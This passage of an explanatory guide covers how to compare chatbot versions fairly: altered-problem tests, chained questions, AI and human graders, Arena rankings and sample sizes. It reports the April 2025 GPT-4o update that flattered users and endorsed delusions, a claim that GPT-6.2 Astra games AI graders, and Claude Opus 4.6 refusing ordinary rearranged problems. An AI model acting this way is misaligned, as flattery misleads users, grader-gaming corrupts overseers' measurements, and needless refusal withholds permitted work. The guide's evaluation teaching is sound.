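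Irrelevant facts can still cause errors in harder problems. *Wrong and More Confident* (July 2026) added misleading details to graduate economics problems without changing the answers or the worked solutions. Accuracy fell by about 12 points, and it fell as much for reasoning models as for the others. So the good results on school mathematics may not carry over to harder subjects.

Chaining problems tests whether a model can use its own result in a further step. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024), Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues joined 1,200 pairs of GSM8K questions so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. A model has to get both right, so its expected score is the product of its scores on the separate questions. If it gets 95% of the first questions right and 90% of the second, it should solve 85.5% of the pairs. If it solves only 71%, its scores on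 the separate questions don't explain the 14.5-point gap.

GPT-4o scored 1.1 points below its expected score and the cheaper GPT-4o mini scored 14.2 points below, although both scored above 90% on GSM8K. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the large gaps to models getting distracted by the extra text and making mistakes on the follow-up question. Contamination was probably not the cause, because most models did about as well on questions with changed numbers as on the originals.

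Chaining problems together can also show whether an improvement carries over to longer problems. Additional training to follow instructions raised Gemma 2 9B's score by 22.8 points on GSM8K but only 4.8 on the chained problems. For Llama 3 70B, the gains were 8.6 points on GSM8K and 19.0 on the chained problems. On GSM8K alone, Gemma's update would have looked like the larger improvement.

Another kind of alteration keeps a puzzle looking familiar but changes what it requires, so the usual solution is wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found that eleven leading models often repeated the standard solution to a well-known puzzle after such a change. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also responded to how problems looked rather than to what they required. Those models ran without extended thinking, so the result may not apply to a subscriber who uses a higher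 thinking level.

### The problem of Alice's sisters

Changing only the numbers in a problem can sometimes make a model fail. Suppose Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, gave many models versions of this problem with different small numbers. GPT-4 was almost always right with one pair of numbers and almost always wrong with another.

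Each variation had 60 tries, so chance can't explain the swing. The differences between sets in *GSM-Symbolic* are weaker evidence. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores over 50 sets of variants differed by more than 12 points, but each set had only 100 questions, so chance alone could produce a range that wide.

Nezhurina and colleagues also checked whether the models lacked a basic skill the problem requires. They kept the sentence about Alice's brothers and sisters but asked how many girls there were in total. The answer is the same as in the original problem, and models that had failed the original got this version right for nearly all the numbers of siblings tested. The models could count Alice among the girls, but often didn't when asked how many sisters her brother had.

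The problem became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the following month, solved it almost every time but did badly on a very similar unpublished problem with both Alice and Bob in the family. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect contamination. To test this, they trained a small Llama model on the published problem, and its scores then showed the same pattern. Contamination could therefore have produced Claude's results, but the experiment doesn't show that it did. The problem also had only about a month to enter the training data before Claude's release.

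Reasoning models did better on average, but their results still varied. On a version about Alice's friends, DeepSeek-R1 was right 59% of the time and o1-mini 53%. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored 94% on a competition mathematics benchmark but only 0.3% on the friends problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini, however, varied little and averaged above 70% on three versions of the problem.

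Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. The closest evidence on more recent ones comes from other altered problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the form of problems from a mathematics competition in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for two smaller open models. The best recent models therefore seem much less fragile than GPT-4 was, at least on mathematics.

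### Comparing the drops of two versions

To compare two versions, the tester gives both of them the original questions and the altered ones. These scores are invented.

| | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 70% | 66% | 4 |
| New version | 80% | 68% | 12 |
| New version's lead | 10 | 2 | |

The new version leads by 10 points on the original questions but by only 2 on the altered ones. Contamination could explain this, since the new version may have memorized some of the originals. But the altered questions may also be harder. If they are 4 points harder for any model, that accounts for the old version's entire 4-point drop but only 4 points of the new version's 12-point drop, leaving 8 points to explain.

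Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the variants in *GSM-Symbolic* contained larger numbers than the original questions, which makes the arithmetic harder. They retested 20 of the open models with a method that gives each template its own level of difficulty, because 50 variants of one problem are not 50 independent questions. Only eight models showed a change that chance was unlikely to explain. For four of those, the change was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for the size of the numbers.

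One of the eight, Microsoft's small model phi-2, no longer showed a significant drop when it wrote a short program to do the calculations. It could apparently plan the solution but had made mistakes in the arithmetic. Two other models did worse only with the original prompt, and larger numbers affected them little or not at all. Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation for these two models' results than learned patterns.

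This reanalysis shows that a drop can have several causes, and that the tester has to rule out extra difficulty before attributing the drop to memorization. The other 12 models may still have had a small drop, which would be hard to detect with only 100 original questions. The reanalysis also covers only models from 2024 or earlier with fewer than 30 billion weights.

The simplest way to avoid making the altered questions harder is to choose new numbers of the same size as the old ones. Changing the order of the sentences instead keeps every number the same, so the arithmetic gets no harder. According to an overview in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), reordering alone has lowered accuracy on deductive problems by more than 30%. The tester can also give the original and altered questions to people, or to an older model whose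 training data ended before the originals came out. That model can't have memorised either set, so any drop in its accuracy on the altered questions is an estimate of the added difficulty.

The size of the drop alone is not a good measure of reasoning. A version that scores 5% on the original questions can't lose more than 5 points, while a much better version might fall from 90% to 80%. A fall from 98% to 96% is only 2 points but doubles the number of errors. It is therefore best to report both scores for each version and compare the versions mainly on the altered questions.

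The tester should also read some of the wrong answers, because refusals can lower a model's score as well as poor reasoning. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by an average of 52%, mostly because the model refused to work on problems with rearranged symbols.

### Choosing questions of medium difficulty

Questions separate two versions best when each version gets them right some of the time. A question that both always get right, or both always get wrong, adds nothing to the comparison. The tester therefore needs questions of medium difficulty, and how the tester picks them can determine which version scores higher.

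Testing only questions that the old version got wrong can make the new version look better even if it isn't, which may have happened in OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Sol. Suppose the old version has a 60% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. The tester asks each question once and keeps the 400 or so that it gets wrong. If the same version answers those 400 again, it will get about 240 right, so its score on them will rise from 0% to 60% without any change to the model.

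Retesting the old version on the selected questions corrects only part of this error. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions are about geometry and half are about logic, and one version is better at geometry and the other at logic.

| | Geometry | Logic | All 1,000 questions | The 400 that the old version failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% | 40% | 60% | 50% on a new try |
| New version | 40% | 80% | 60% | 70% |

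The old version fails 100 geometry questions and 300 logic questions, so the selected set is mostly logic questions, which the new version is better at. The new version leads by 20 points on that set even though the two are equally good overall.

Choosing questions that a model failed also collects flawed questions, since a model is more likely to fail when the official answer is wrong or the tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI chose its 138 SWE-bench tasks this way to look for flaws. A tester who used the same tasks to measure hard programming would have had a set that was more than half defective.

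A fairer method is to run both versions on a large pool of questions and calculate their combined success rate on each one. The tester keeps the questions with a combined rate between, say, 20% and 80%, discards the answers from this trial run, and tests both versions again on the questions that remain. In the example above, geometry and logic questions both have a combined rate of 60%, so the tester keeps both kinds and the versions tie. The tester can also use a model from another company to choose the questions, as long as its strengths don't closely match those of either version.

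Even fairly chosen medium-difficulty questions exaggerate the difference most users would notice. If only a fifth of a person's requests are of medium difficulty and the versions do equally well on the rest, a 10-point lead on the test amounts to 2 points in everyday use. To support a claim about the product, the tester should also report results on a random sample of ordinary requests.

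## Grading the answers and using people's preferences

After both versions have answered the questions, a grader decides which answers are right or which are better. The grader can be a program with an answer key, an AI model or a person. Each makes mistakes, which can favour one version.

| Grader | Suits | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Program with an answer key | Questions with one short answer | Rejects a right answer in an unexpected form |
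| AI model | Essays, explanations and answers that can take many forms | Is harsher or milder than people, and changes with its own updates |
| People | Clarity, usefulness and anything without a key | Respond to length, tone and the name of the model |

### Answer keys and answers a program can't read

A program has to find the final answer in a model's text before it can compare it with the answer key. If the old version ends with "190" and the new one with "Oliver therefore has one hundred and ninety kiwis", the program may find no answer in the second text or pick up a number from the working instead. The new version then loses a point even though its arithmetic is right. GPT-4's code lost points in a similar way in 2023 because of formatting marks.

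To find such errors, the tester reads every answer that the program didn't mark as right. These results are invented.

| Outcome on 100 questions | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the program recognised it | 70 | 64 |
| Right, but the program missed it | 1 | 11 |
| Wrong | 27 | 20 |
| Refusal | 1 | 3 |
| Cut off before the final answer | 1 | 2 |

By the program's count, the new version is 6 points worse. After the correction, it is 4 points better, with 75 right answers against 71. It would still lead by 75 to 73 even if the old version had correctly answered both questions where it refused or was cut off, and the new version had correctly answered none of its five.

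Refusals and cut-off answers count as failures when the claim is about the product, because the user gets no answer. If the claim is about reasoning, it is better to report them separately than to leave them out, which can inflate the score of a version that refuses mainly the hard questions. Cut-off answers are easy to find in an API test because the API records when a reply reaches the length limit. The tester can then raise the limit and rerun those questions for both versions.

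Questions that fail for technical reasons need the same care. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex*, the company used to report SWE-bench Verified scores on only 477 of the 500 tasks because some couldn't run on its computers, but it later fixed this and reported on all 500. A model that solved 358 of the 477 would have scored 75%. On the full set, it would score between 71.6% and 76.2%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. If one version was tested before such a change and another after it, they are comparable only on the 477 tasks they share.

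### Whether to grade the reasoning as well

Grading with an answer key gives full marks for lucky guesses. A model that can work out 40% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest will score about 70%. A grader who reads the explanations can catch some of those guesses, for instance when a model correctly recommends driving to the car wash but gives the reason that 50 metres is a long way to walk.

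But the explanation may not show how the model reached its answer, and a grader outside the company usually sees only what the model wrote for the user. A terser version could lose marks for leaving out steps it took.

The main comparison should therefore be based on the answer, with a separate score for the explanation. The explanation score matters to a student who wants to learn the method, and it can show when a right answer came from faulty reasoning. A combined score would hide whether a new version solves more problems or just writes longer explanations.

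### AI graders and their updates

Grading thousands of explanations by hand is slow, so testers often use an AI model instead. But the grading model's judgement can also change when its provider updates it. Sunkavalli (2026) measured this on student essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*. Sunkavalli preregistered the August 2026 study, which means setting the predictions and the analysis before collecting the data. The evidence for that order comes from Sunkavalli's own records, since the public copy of the plan was posted afterwards.

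Twelve AI models graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and eleven of them also graded 1,400 English essays. Each model graded every essay three times. ENEM scores run from 0 to 1,000 and are the sum of five marks, each given in steps of 40. When a model gave an invalid mark, such as 100, a rule fixed in advance changed it to the nearest valid one, and the original stayed on record.

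The table compares five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays. Agreement with the human scores is a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Large disagreements lower it more than small ones.

| Update of the grader | Change in average score | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
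| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

All five changes in severity were too large to be due to chance. Agreement also changed in four of the five updates, although Sunkavalli had predicted that only severity would change. With Sonnet, agreement rose in one update and fell in the next, so newer graders aren't reliably better.

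Despite the fall, Sonnet 4.6 ranked the essays about as well as Sonnet 4.5 did, but it placed them much lower on the scale. Its scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the human scores, compared with 0.51 for Sonnet 4.5.

Suppose a tester has Sonnet 4.5 grade the old chatbot's essays, and months later has Sonnet 4.6 grade the new chatbot's. If the essays are equally good, the new chatbot will appear to have lost 133 points. If the tester selects the grader by an alias, the grader can change without the tester noticing. Having the grader mark everything several times doesn't help. Sunkavalli found that repetition made the scores more stable but not more accurate.

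A tester can detect most such changes by having both versions of the grader mark the same small, fixed set of essays. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, while detecting the 19-point change took about 100. Adjusting each version's scores using 100 human-graded essays removed almost all of the false 133-point drop on average, though a single adjustment could still be off by about 13 points.

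These figures come from essays, where the grader has to decide how many points a good essay deserves. A grader's severity matters much less when it only has to check whether an answer matches "190". All the models ran on one company's platform, so changes in the serving software may have contributed to the results. A cap of 100 tokens also kept the graders from writing out reasons before giving a score. The human scores for the ENEM essays came from essay-correction websites that gave no information about the raters. That affects how harsh each model seems compared with human raters, but not the differences between versions.

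It is safest to save every answer and have one fixed grader mark both versions' answers in the same run, without knowing which version wrote which. The answers should be in random order, with any model names removed. A grader from a third company is preferable, since a model may favour answers in its own style. If the grader becomes unavailable, as Sonnet 4 did partway through Sunkavalli's study, the tester can have another one mark all the saved answers again.

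The correctness of an answer and the quality of its explanation need to be graded in separate requests, because a grader's general impression can influence both marks. This effect fell by about half when Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models give each of the five essay marks in a separate request.

A fixed grader can still make more mistakes on one version's answers, so a person should check a sample from each. Suppose both versions are right 80% of the time, but the grader wrongly rejects 2% of the old version's right answers and 8% of the new version's, perhaps because the new one writes its formulas differently. The scores will be 78.4% and 73.6%, a gap of almost 5 points caused entirely by grading errors. The check can start with the questions on which the grader gave the versions different marks, because those produce the gap, and then add a random sample of the rest.

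A new version may also have become better at pleasing AI graders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. This is one commentator's impression, but it is a good reason to include human graders when the task has no answer key.

### How votes become a ranking

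The best-known source of human judgements is Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, reported over 3 million votes on more than 400 models.

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every chatbot a score and predicts each vote from the difference between two scores. Simply counting wins would favor chatbots that met weak opponents. On the usual scale, the chance that a chatbot with score A beats one with score B is 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). A program looks for the scores that make the actual votes most likely. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 17 points means winning just over 52%.

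The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, A's score will be 200 points above C's, which predicts that A would beat C in 76% of votes. This assumes that all the votes reflect the same kind of quality. If the A–B votes came mostly from programmers and the B–C votes from people chatting, the prediction may be wrong.

Arena may retire the old version of a chatbot before the new one arrives. If the two versions were never on the site together, their scores depend entirely on the other models each was compared with. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena had stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models without announcing it.

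### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also criticised Arena for letting companies test several unreleased variants of a model and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Scores vary by chance, so the best of many tends to be too high. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

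Arena replied that those two scores' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company can exploit noise by choosing the highest score. Willison similarly complained that Arena's first response didn't address the practice of picking the best variant.

The size of the advantage is less clear. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave gains of 50 to 100 points, but Arena objected that they had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes came in. For smaller tests with a margin of error of 20 points, a rough calculation suggests that the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average, which would raise its predicted win rate in an even match from 50% to 53%.

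Arena also argued that private testing helps companies find their best model, and that any company may do it. If a company had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena promised to mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. New votes remove the luck from the score, but the company has still selected the variant that voters like best, which may not be the one that reasons best. Several of the critics work for Cohere, which competes on the site, and Arena has a reputation to defend, but the main statistical point doesn't depend on either side's motives.

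Singh and colleagues add that the model on the leaderboard may not be the one the public can use. A subscriber who relies on an Arena score should check that the model's name and date on the leaderboard match those of the version they use.

### Length, style and agreeableness

Voters often can't tell which of two answers to a hard question is right, so they may judge quality by length, layout and how confident each answer sounds. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can become fitted to the formats and subjects popular on Arena.

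Singh and colleagues tested this by training a model on different shares of Arena data. When the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks benefited little. Arena pointed out that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't measure human votes. The experiment still shows that a model can get much better at one style of test without improving much elsewhere.

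A tester can check whether length affects the votes by separating the pairs in which the new version's answer is longer from the rest. Suppose the new version wins 60% of votes overall and gives the longer answer in 80% of pairs. If it wins 65% of those pairs and only 40% of the others, length probably explains much of its lead, though the longer answers may also contain something useful. A stricter check is to look only at pairs in which both answers are right, because any preference there must be based on something other than correctness.

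Agreeableness is harder to notice, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025. Over 24 and 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the update even supported delusions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version on the 28th, which took about a day.

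OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its benchmarks, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision.

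Those signals may also have helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, to the model's training. In its early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A person who rates a single reply may enjoy the praise and see the harm only after days of bad advice.

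A tester can measure agreeableness by asking each question twice in separate chats, once plainly and once with a wrong answer that the user claims to believe. If the old version's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% when the wrong answer is included, and the new version's falls from 84% to 66%, the new version is better at the plain questions but is more easily swayed by the user's mistake. People voting on the answers might favour the new version for both reasons.

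People can also dislike a model that reasons well. Mowshowitz considers GPT-6.2 Astra very intelligent but reports that most people's feedback was negative because the model often misjudged what they wanted. The early testers whom Keverenge describes praised it for finding problems that other models had missed, but complained that it was hard to work with. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had more to do to make the models "nice to work with". Low user ratings would therefore have been poor evidence that Astra reasoned badly.

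### Complaints that a model has got worse

Complaints often start within days of a release, as they did with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had set expectations very high by calling it the world's most intelligent model and reporting a score of 98% on the hardest part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The Chinese technology news outlet 快科技 reported in *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026) that by the middle of the month, praise had turned into complaints that the model had become stupid. Users in China seemed to be affected most, and many believed OpenAI was sending their messages to a weaker model.

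Some of them used a web page that was supposed to identify the model. The user gave Astra three challenges from the page and pasted in the replies. Language models asked for random numbers tend to pick certain ones more often, and the page used these habits as a fingerprint. This might detect a switch to another model, but a result means little unless the page's makers have measured how often it misidentifies a genuine Astra. The test also can't detect a fault that leaves the model's number choices unchanged.

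The complaints were partly right. 财闻's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) lists several fixes that Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of Codex, announced on 12 September. Skills, which are saved instructions for particular jobs, had been written for earlier models and came into play too often with Astra, sometimes preventing it from checking its work. An optional experiment in handling long conversations could make Astra stop early or reply to old messages, and had affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users. Some servers had the wrong settings, which measurably lowered the quality of their answers. None of these faults was a secret switch to a weaker model, as many users had guessed.

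In the autumn of 2025, users complained that Codex had got worse, although OpenAI's figures showed no sign of it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes this earlier investigation, in which a team spent a week testing possible causes and found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug made the model change languages in mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also did worse after summarising a long conversation to make room for more, and a growing share of sessions used that feature. Users had meanwhile connected more and more tools, which could lower quality even if the model stayed the same.

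That last finding is an example of shifting tasks. People tend to give a new chatbot easy requests and move on to harder ones as they come to trust it. If a model gets 95% of easy requests right and 60% of hard ones, a user whose requests are 80% easy will see it succeed 88% of the time. When only 40% are easy, the figure drops to 74%.

Expectations can change how people judge the same answer. Someone who has just paid for "the most intelligent model" may overlook a vague reply in the first week and resent a similar one in the third. People also remember a ridiculous mistake more easily than twenty adequate answers.

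Chance alone produces many apparent declines. If a million users each ask ten questions a week of a model whose accuracy stays at 80%, about 12,000 of them will get at least nine right answers one week and no more than five the next. Just as many will see the opposite, but they have less reason to post about it. We should therefore expect many sincere complaints on forums even if the model hasn't changed.

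Complaints still deserve attention, because users try far more combinations of settings, tools and long conversations than any test does. Users who complained about Claude Code in spring 2026 turned out to be right, and Anthropic's tests had missed the causes. In 2025 the company traced weeks of poor answers from Claude to three overlapping bugs, as Posit's *2025-09-26 AI Newsletter* (2025) recounts. A test from one ordinary account will almost certainly miss a fault that affects 5,000 people among millions.

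Complaints are most useful for deciding what to test. "Astra answers an earlier message after about 30 turns" is specific enough to test, unlike "Astra has become stupid." A useful report includes the full conversation and the settings. Tibo's team improved the feedback command in Codex so that engineers could trace a bad session to the hardware it had run on. The tester then repeats the conversation several times, and also runs it on the previous version if that is still available. The number of complaints is a poor measure of the size of a fault, since it also depends on how many people use the product and how much attention the subject is getting.

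### A blind test for a small group

Six people can find out in a few evenings whether they prefer a new version and whether it gives them more right answers. One person organises the test and doesn't vote. Before anyone sees an answer, the other five each write eight questions from their own work or studies and note what a right answer to each must contain.

The organiser puts all 40 questions to both versions on the same day, each in a new temporary chat and with the settings the group wants to compare. The organiser then copies the answers into plain text, removes any mention of a model's name and tosses a coin to decide which answer in each pair is labelled A. Ten extra pairs contain two answers from the same version. If voters choose A in nearly all of these, they are favouring its position.

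The person who wrote a question marks both answers right or wrong, using the note. Without discussing it, that person and two others then vote for the answer they prefer, and the majority decides. At the end, everyone guesses which answers came from the newer version. If they nearly always guess correctly, the test wasn't really blind, and their expectations may have affected the votes.

Suppose the group prefers the new version on 28 questions and the old one on 12. If the versions were equally appealing, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. If the new version also got 32 answers right and the old one 31, the group has good evidence that it likes the new version better, but almost none that the new version reasons better. If the preferred answers were mostly the longer ones, the organiser can ask both versions for answers of about 100 words and repeat the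 vote.

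## How many questions and repeats are needed

In the blind test, the new version's one extra right answer out of 40 meant little, because the old version might have scored higher on another 40 questions of the same kind, or on a second try at the same 40. A tester therefore has to estimate how large a difference chance alone could produce, and ask enough questions to distinguish a real gain from chance.

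The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an endless supply of similar ones. If a version gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). A score of 70% on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, in this case from about 64% to 76%. If many testers each drew 200 questions from the same supply and calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the version's score on the whole supply. The interval allows only for chance, not for contamination, unequal thinking time or a grader that misreads one version's answers.

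### Comparing versions question by question

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot's free and paid tiers the same 200 questions, once each. The free tier gets 140 right and the paid tier gets 150.

| | Paid tier right | Paid tier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Free tier right | 125 | 15 |
| Free tier wrong | 25 | 35 |

The tiers had the same result on 160 of the 200 questions, so the 5-point difference comes entirely from the other 40. Only the paid tier got 25 of those right (b), and only the free tier got the other 15 right (c). With n = 200 questions, the difference is (b − c)/n, or 10/200. Its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, which is √39.5/200, or 3.1 points. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to +11 points, so the paid tier may be anywhere from slightly worse to much better.

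This comparison is paired because both tiers answer the same questions. A tester who treated the scores as coming from unrelated sets of questions would combine their separate standard errors and get a standard error of 4.5 points for the difference, which widens the margin from about 6 points to 9. Pairing is more precise because questions that are hard for one tier tend to be hard for the other, so an unusually difficult set lowers both scores and changes the difference little.

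McNemar's test uses the same 40 questions. If the tiers were equally good, each of these questions would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The exact test calculates the probability that 40 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 25 to 15, in either direction. This probability, the p-value, is about 0.15, so the result isn't statistically significant by the conventional threshold of below 0.05. With many differing questions, a tester can instead calculate (b − c)²/(b + c) and check whether it exceeds 3.84. Here it is 2.5.

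The same two scores can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many questions one tier gets right and the other gets wrong. In each row below, the free tier scores 70% and the paid tier 75%.

| Only paid tier right | Only free tier right | 95% interval for the gain | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | +1.7 to +8.3 | 0.006 |
| 25 | 15 | −1.2 to +11.2 | 0.15 |
| 45 | 35 | −3.7 to +13.7 | 0.31 |

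Someone who sees only the two percentages can't tell which row applies, so it is best to publish the results for each question. Miller recommends reporting at least the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores.

### Choosing the number of questions

Before the test, the tester should decide how small a gain is worth detecting. The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of a significant result is roughly 7.85 × d/g², where d is the share of questions on which the two versions' results differ and g is the true gain. The 7.85 is approximately (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the 5% significance threshold and 0.84 sets the 80% chance.

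If a fifth of the results differ and the true gain is 5 points, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.2/0.05², or 628 questions. The table uses a slightly more exact version, which gives about 625.

| True gain | 10% of results differ | 20% differ | 30% differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 75 | 155 | 235 |
| 5 points | 310 | 625 | 940 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 | 2,615 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 | 5,885 |

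Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. Many announced improvements are only 2 or 3 points, so a test of a few hundred questions usually can't confirm them. Miller advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions. If each version answers every question once, that is enough to detect a 3-point gain when the two versions' results differ on a tenth of the questions, but not when they differ on a fifth.

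With 200 questions and a true gain of 5 points, the tester has only about one chance in three of getting a significant result. A significant result would also overstate the gain. If exactly one version is right on 40 of the questions, the newer version has to win those by at least 27 to 13 for the result to be significant, which is a measured gain of 7 points. People who report only the significant results from small tests will therefore overstate progress, even if their calculations are correct.

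A test needs fewer questions if they are all of medium difficulty. In the earlier example, a 2-point lead over all of a person's requests was a 10-point lead on the fifth that were of medium difficulty. Suppose the two versions' results differ on 6% of all requests, and all of those are in that fifth. A random sample would need about 1,175 requests to detect the lead, but about 235 medium-difficulty requests would be enough, because the results differ on 30% of them.

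### What repeated answers can and cannot reduce

A model that answers a question correctly in 70% of tries will score either 0 or 1 on a single try. Over ten tries, its average will usually be close to 0.7. Repeats reduce this chance variation, but not the variation that comes from the choice of questions.

Miller gives the variance of a score (its standard error squared) as (V + C/K)/n. V is the variance in the model's chance of success between questions, C is the average random variance in a single answer, K is the number of answers per question, and n is the number of questions. In his example, the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so V is 1/12 and C is 1/6.

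| Answers per question | Margin of error, relative to one answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 4 | 71% |
| 10 | 63% |
| Unlimited | 58% |

The first few repeats help most, and no number of repeats can reduce the margin below 58% of its size with one answer per question. Repeats help more in a paired comparison, because pairing has already removed part of the variation between questions. Suppose the two models' chances of success on each question correlate at 0.5. With 198 questions, the smallest gain that can be detected 80% of the time then falls from about 13 percentage points with one answer per question to about 7 with ten. Miller gives 7.5 for ten answers, but he uses a variance of 1/9 where his assumptions give 1/12.

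New questions are still better than repeats when the tester can get them. Under the same assumptions, 1,000 answers from each version would give a margin of about 4.0 points if they covered 1,000 questions, and 5.4 points if they covered 200 questions five times each. Repeats are most useful when good questions are scarce or when the tester wants to know how reliable each version is.

If each version answers 200 questions five times, the tester should average each version's five scores on a question and subtract one average from the other. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of the 200 differences divided by √200. The sample size is 200, not 1,000, because repeated answers to the same question don't count as separate results. McNemar's test no longer applies, because a question now has more than two possible scores.

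### Why temperature zero is not a shortcut

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. Some testers try to remove chance by setting it to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. Miller advises against doing this just to make scores less noisy. If a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, a question it used to get right in 60% of tries will always be answered correctly, and a question it used to get right in 40% will always be answered incorrectly.

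This rounding can change the score. If the chances of success are spread evenly from one third to 1, the average rises from 67% at normal temperature to 75% at zero. It can also increase the variation between questions, which repeats can't reduce. In Miller's example with chances from 0 to 1, this variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. In Cacioli's comparison of Llama 3 and 3.1, single answers at temperature zero missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed.

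Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers either. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the sum. The order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that small change may affect which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer can then differ too.

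Some evidence suggests that hardware can affect even average scores. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran the same small models on five groups of computers. On a mathematics contest, one model's accuracy varied by up to 8% and another's by up to 6%. These runs were not at temperature zero, so some of the variation may come from the random choice of tokens. A tester should run both versions on the same system wherever possible.

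### Contests with 30 questions

Mathematics contests are popular reasoning tests, but most are very short. The 2024 edition of AIME, an American contest, has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small models 20 times each on AIME, on another contest with 40 questions, and on a set of 500 problems. Between runs they changed only the random seed, a number that determines which tokens the software draws. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds, with the largest on the two contests.

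The top of that range is surprisingly high, because chance alone can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points with 30 independent answers. Their later results, from ten runs per model, are more typical. One small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Two runs of that unchanged model would differ by 10 points or more about one time in five.

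Several teams had trained this model further with reinforcement learning and reported better scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the resulting models, all under the same conditions. The table shows the averages of ten runs on two years of the contest.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
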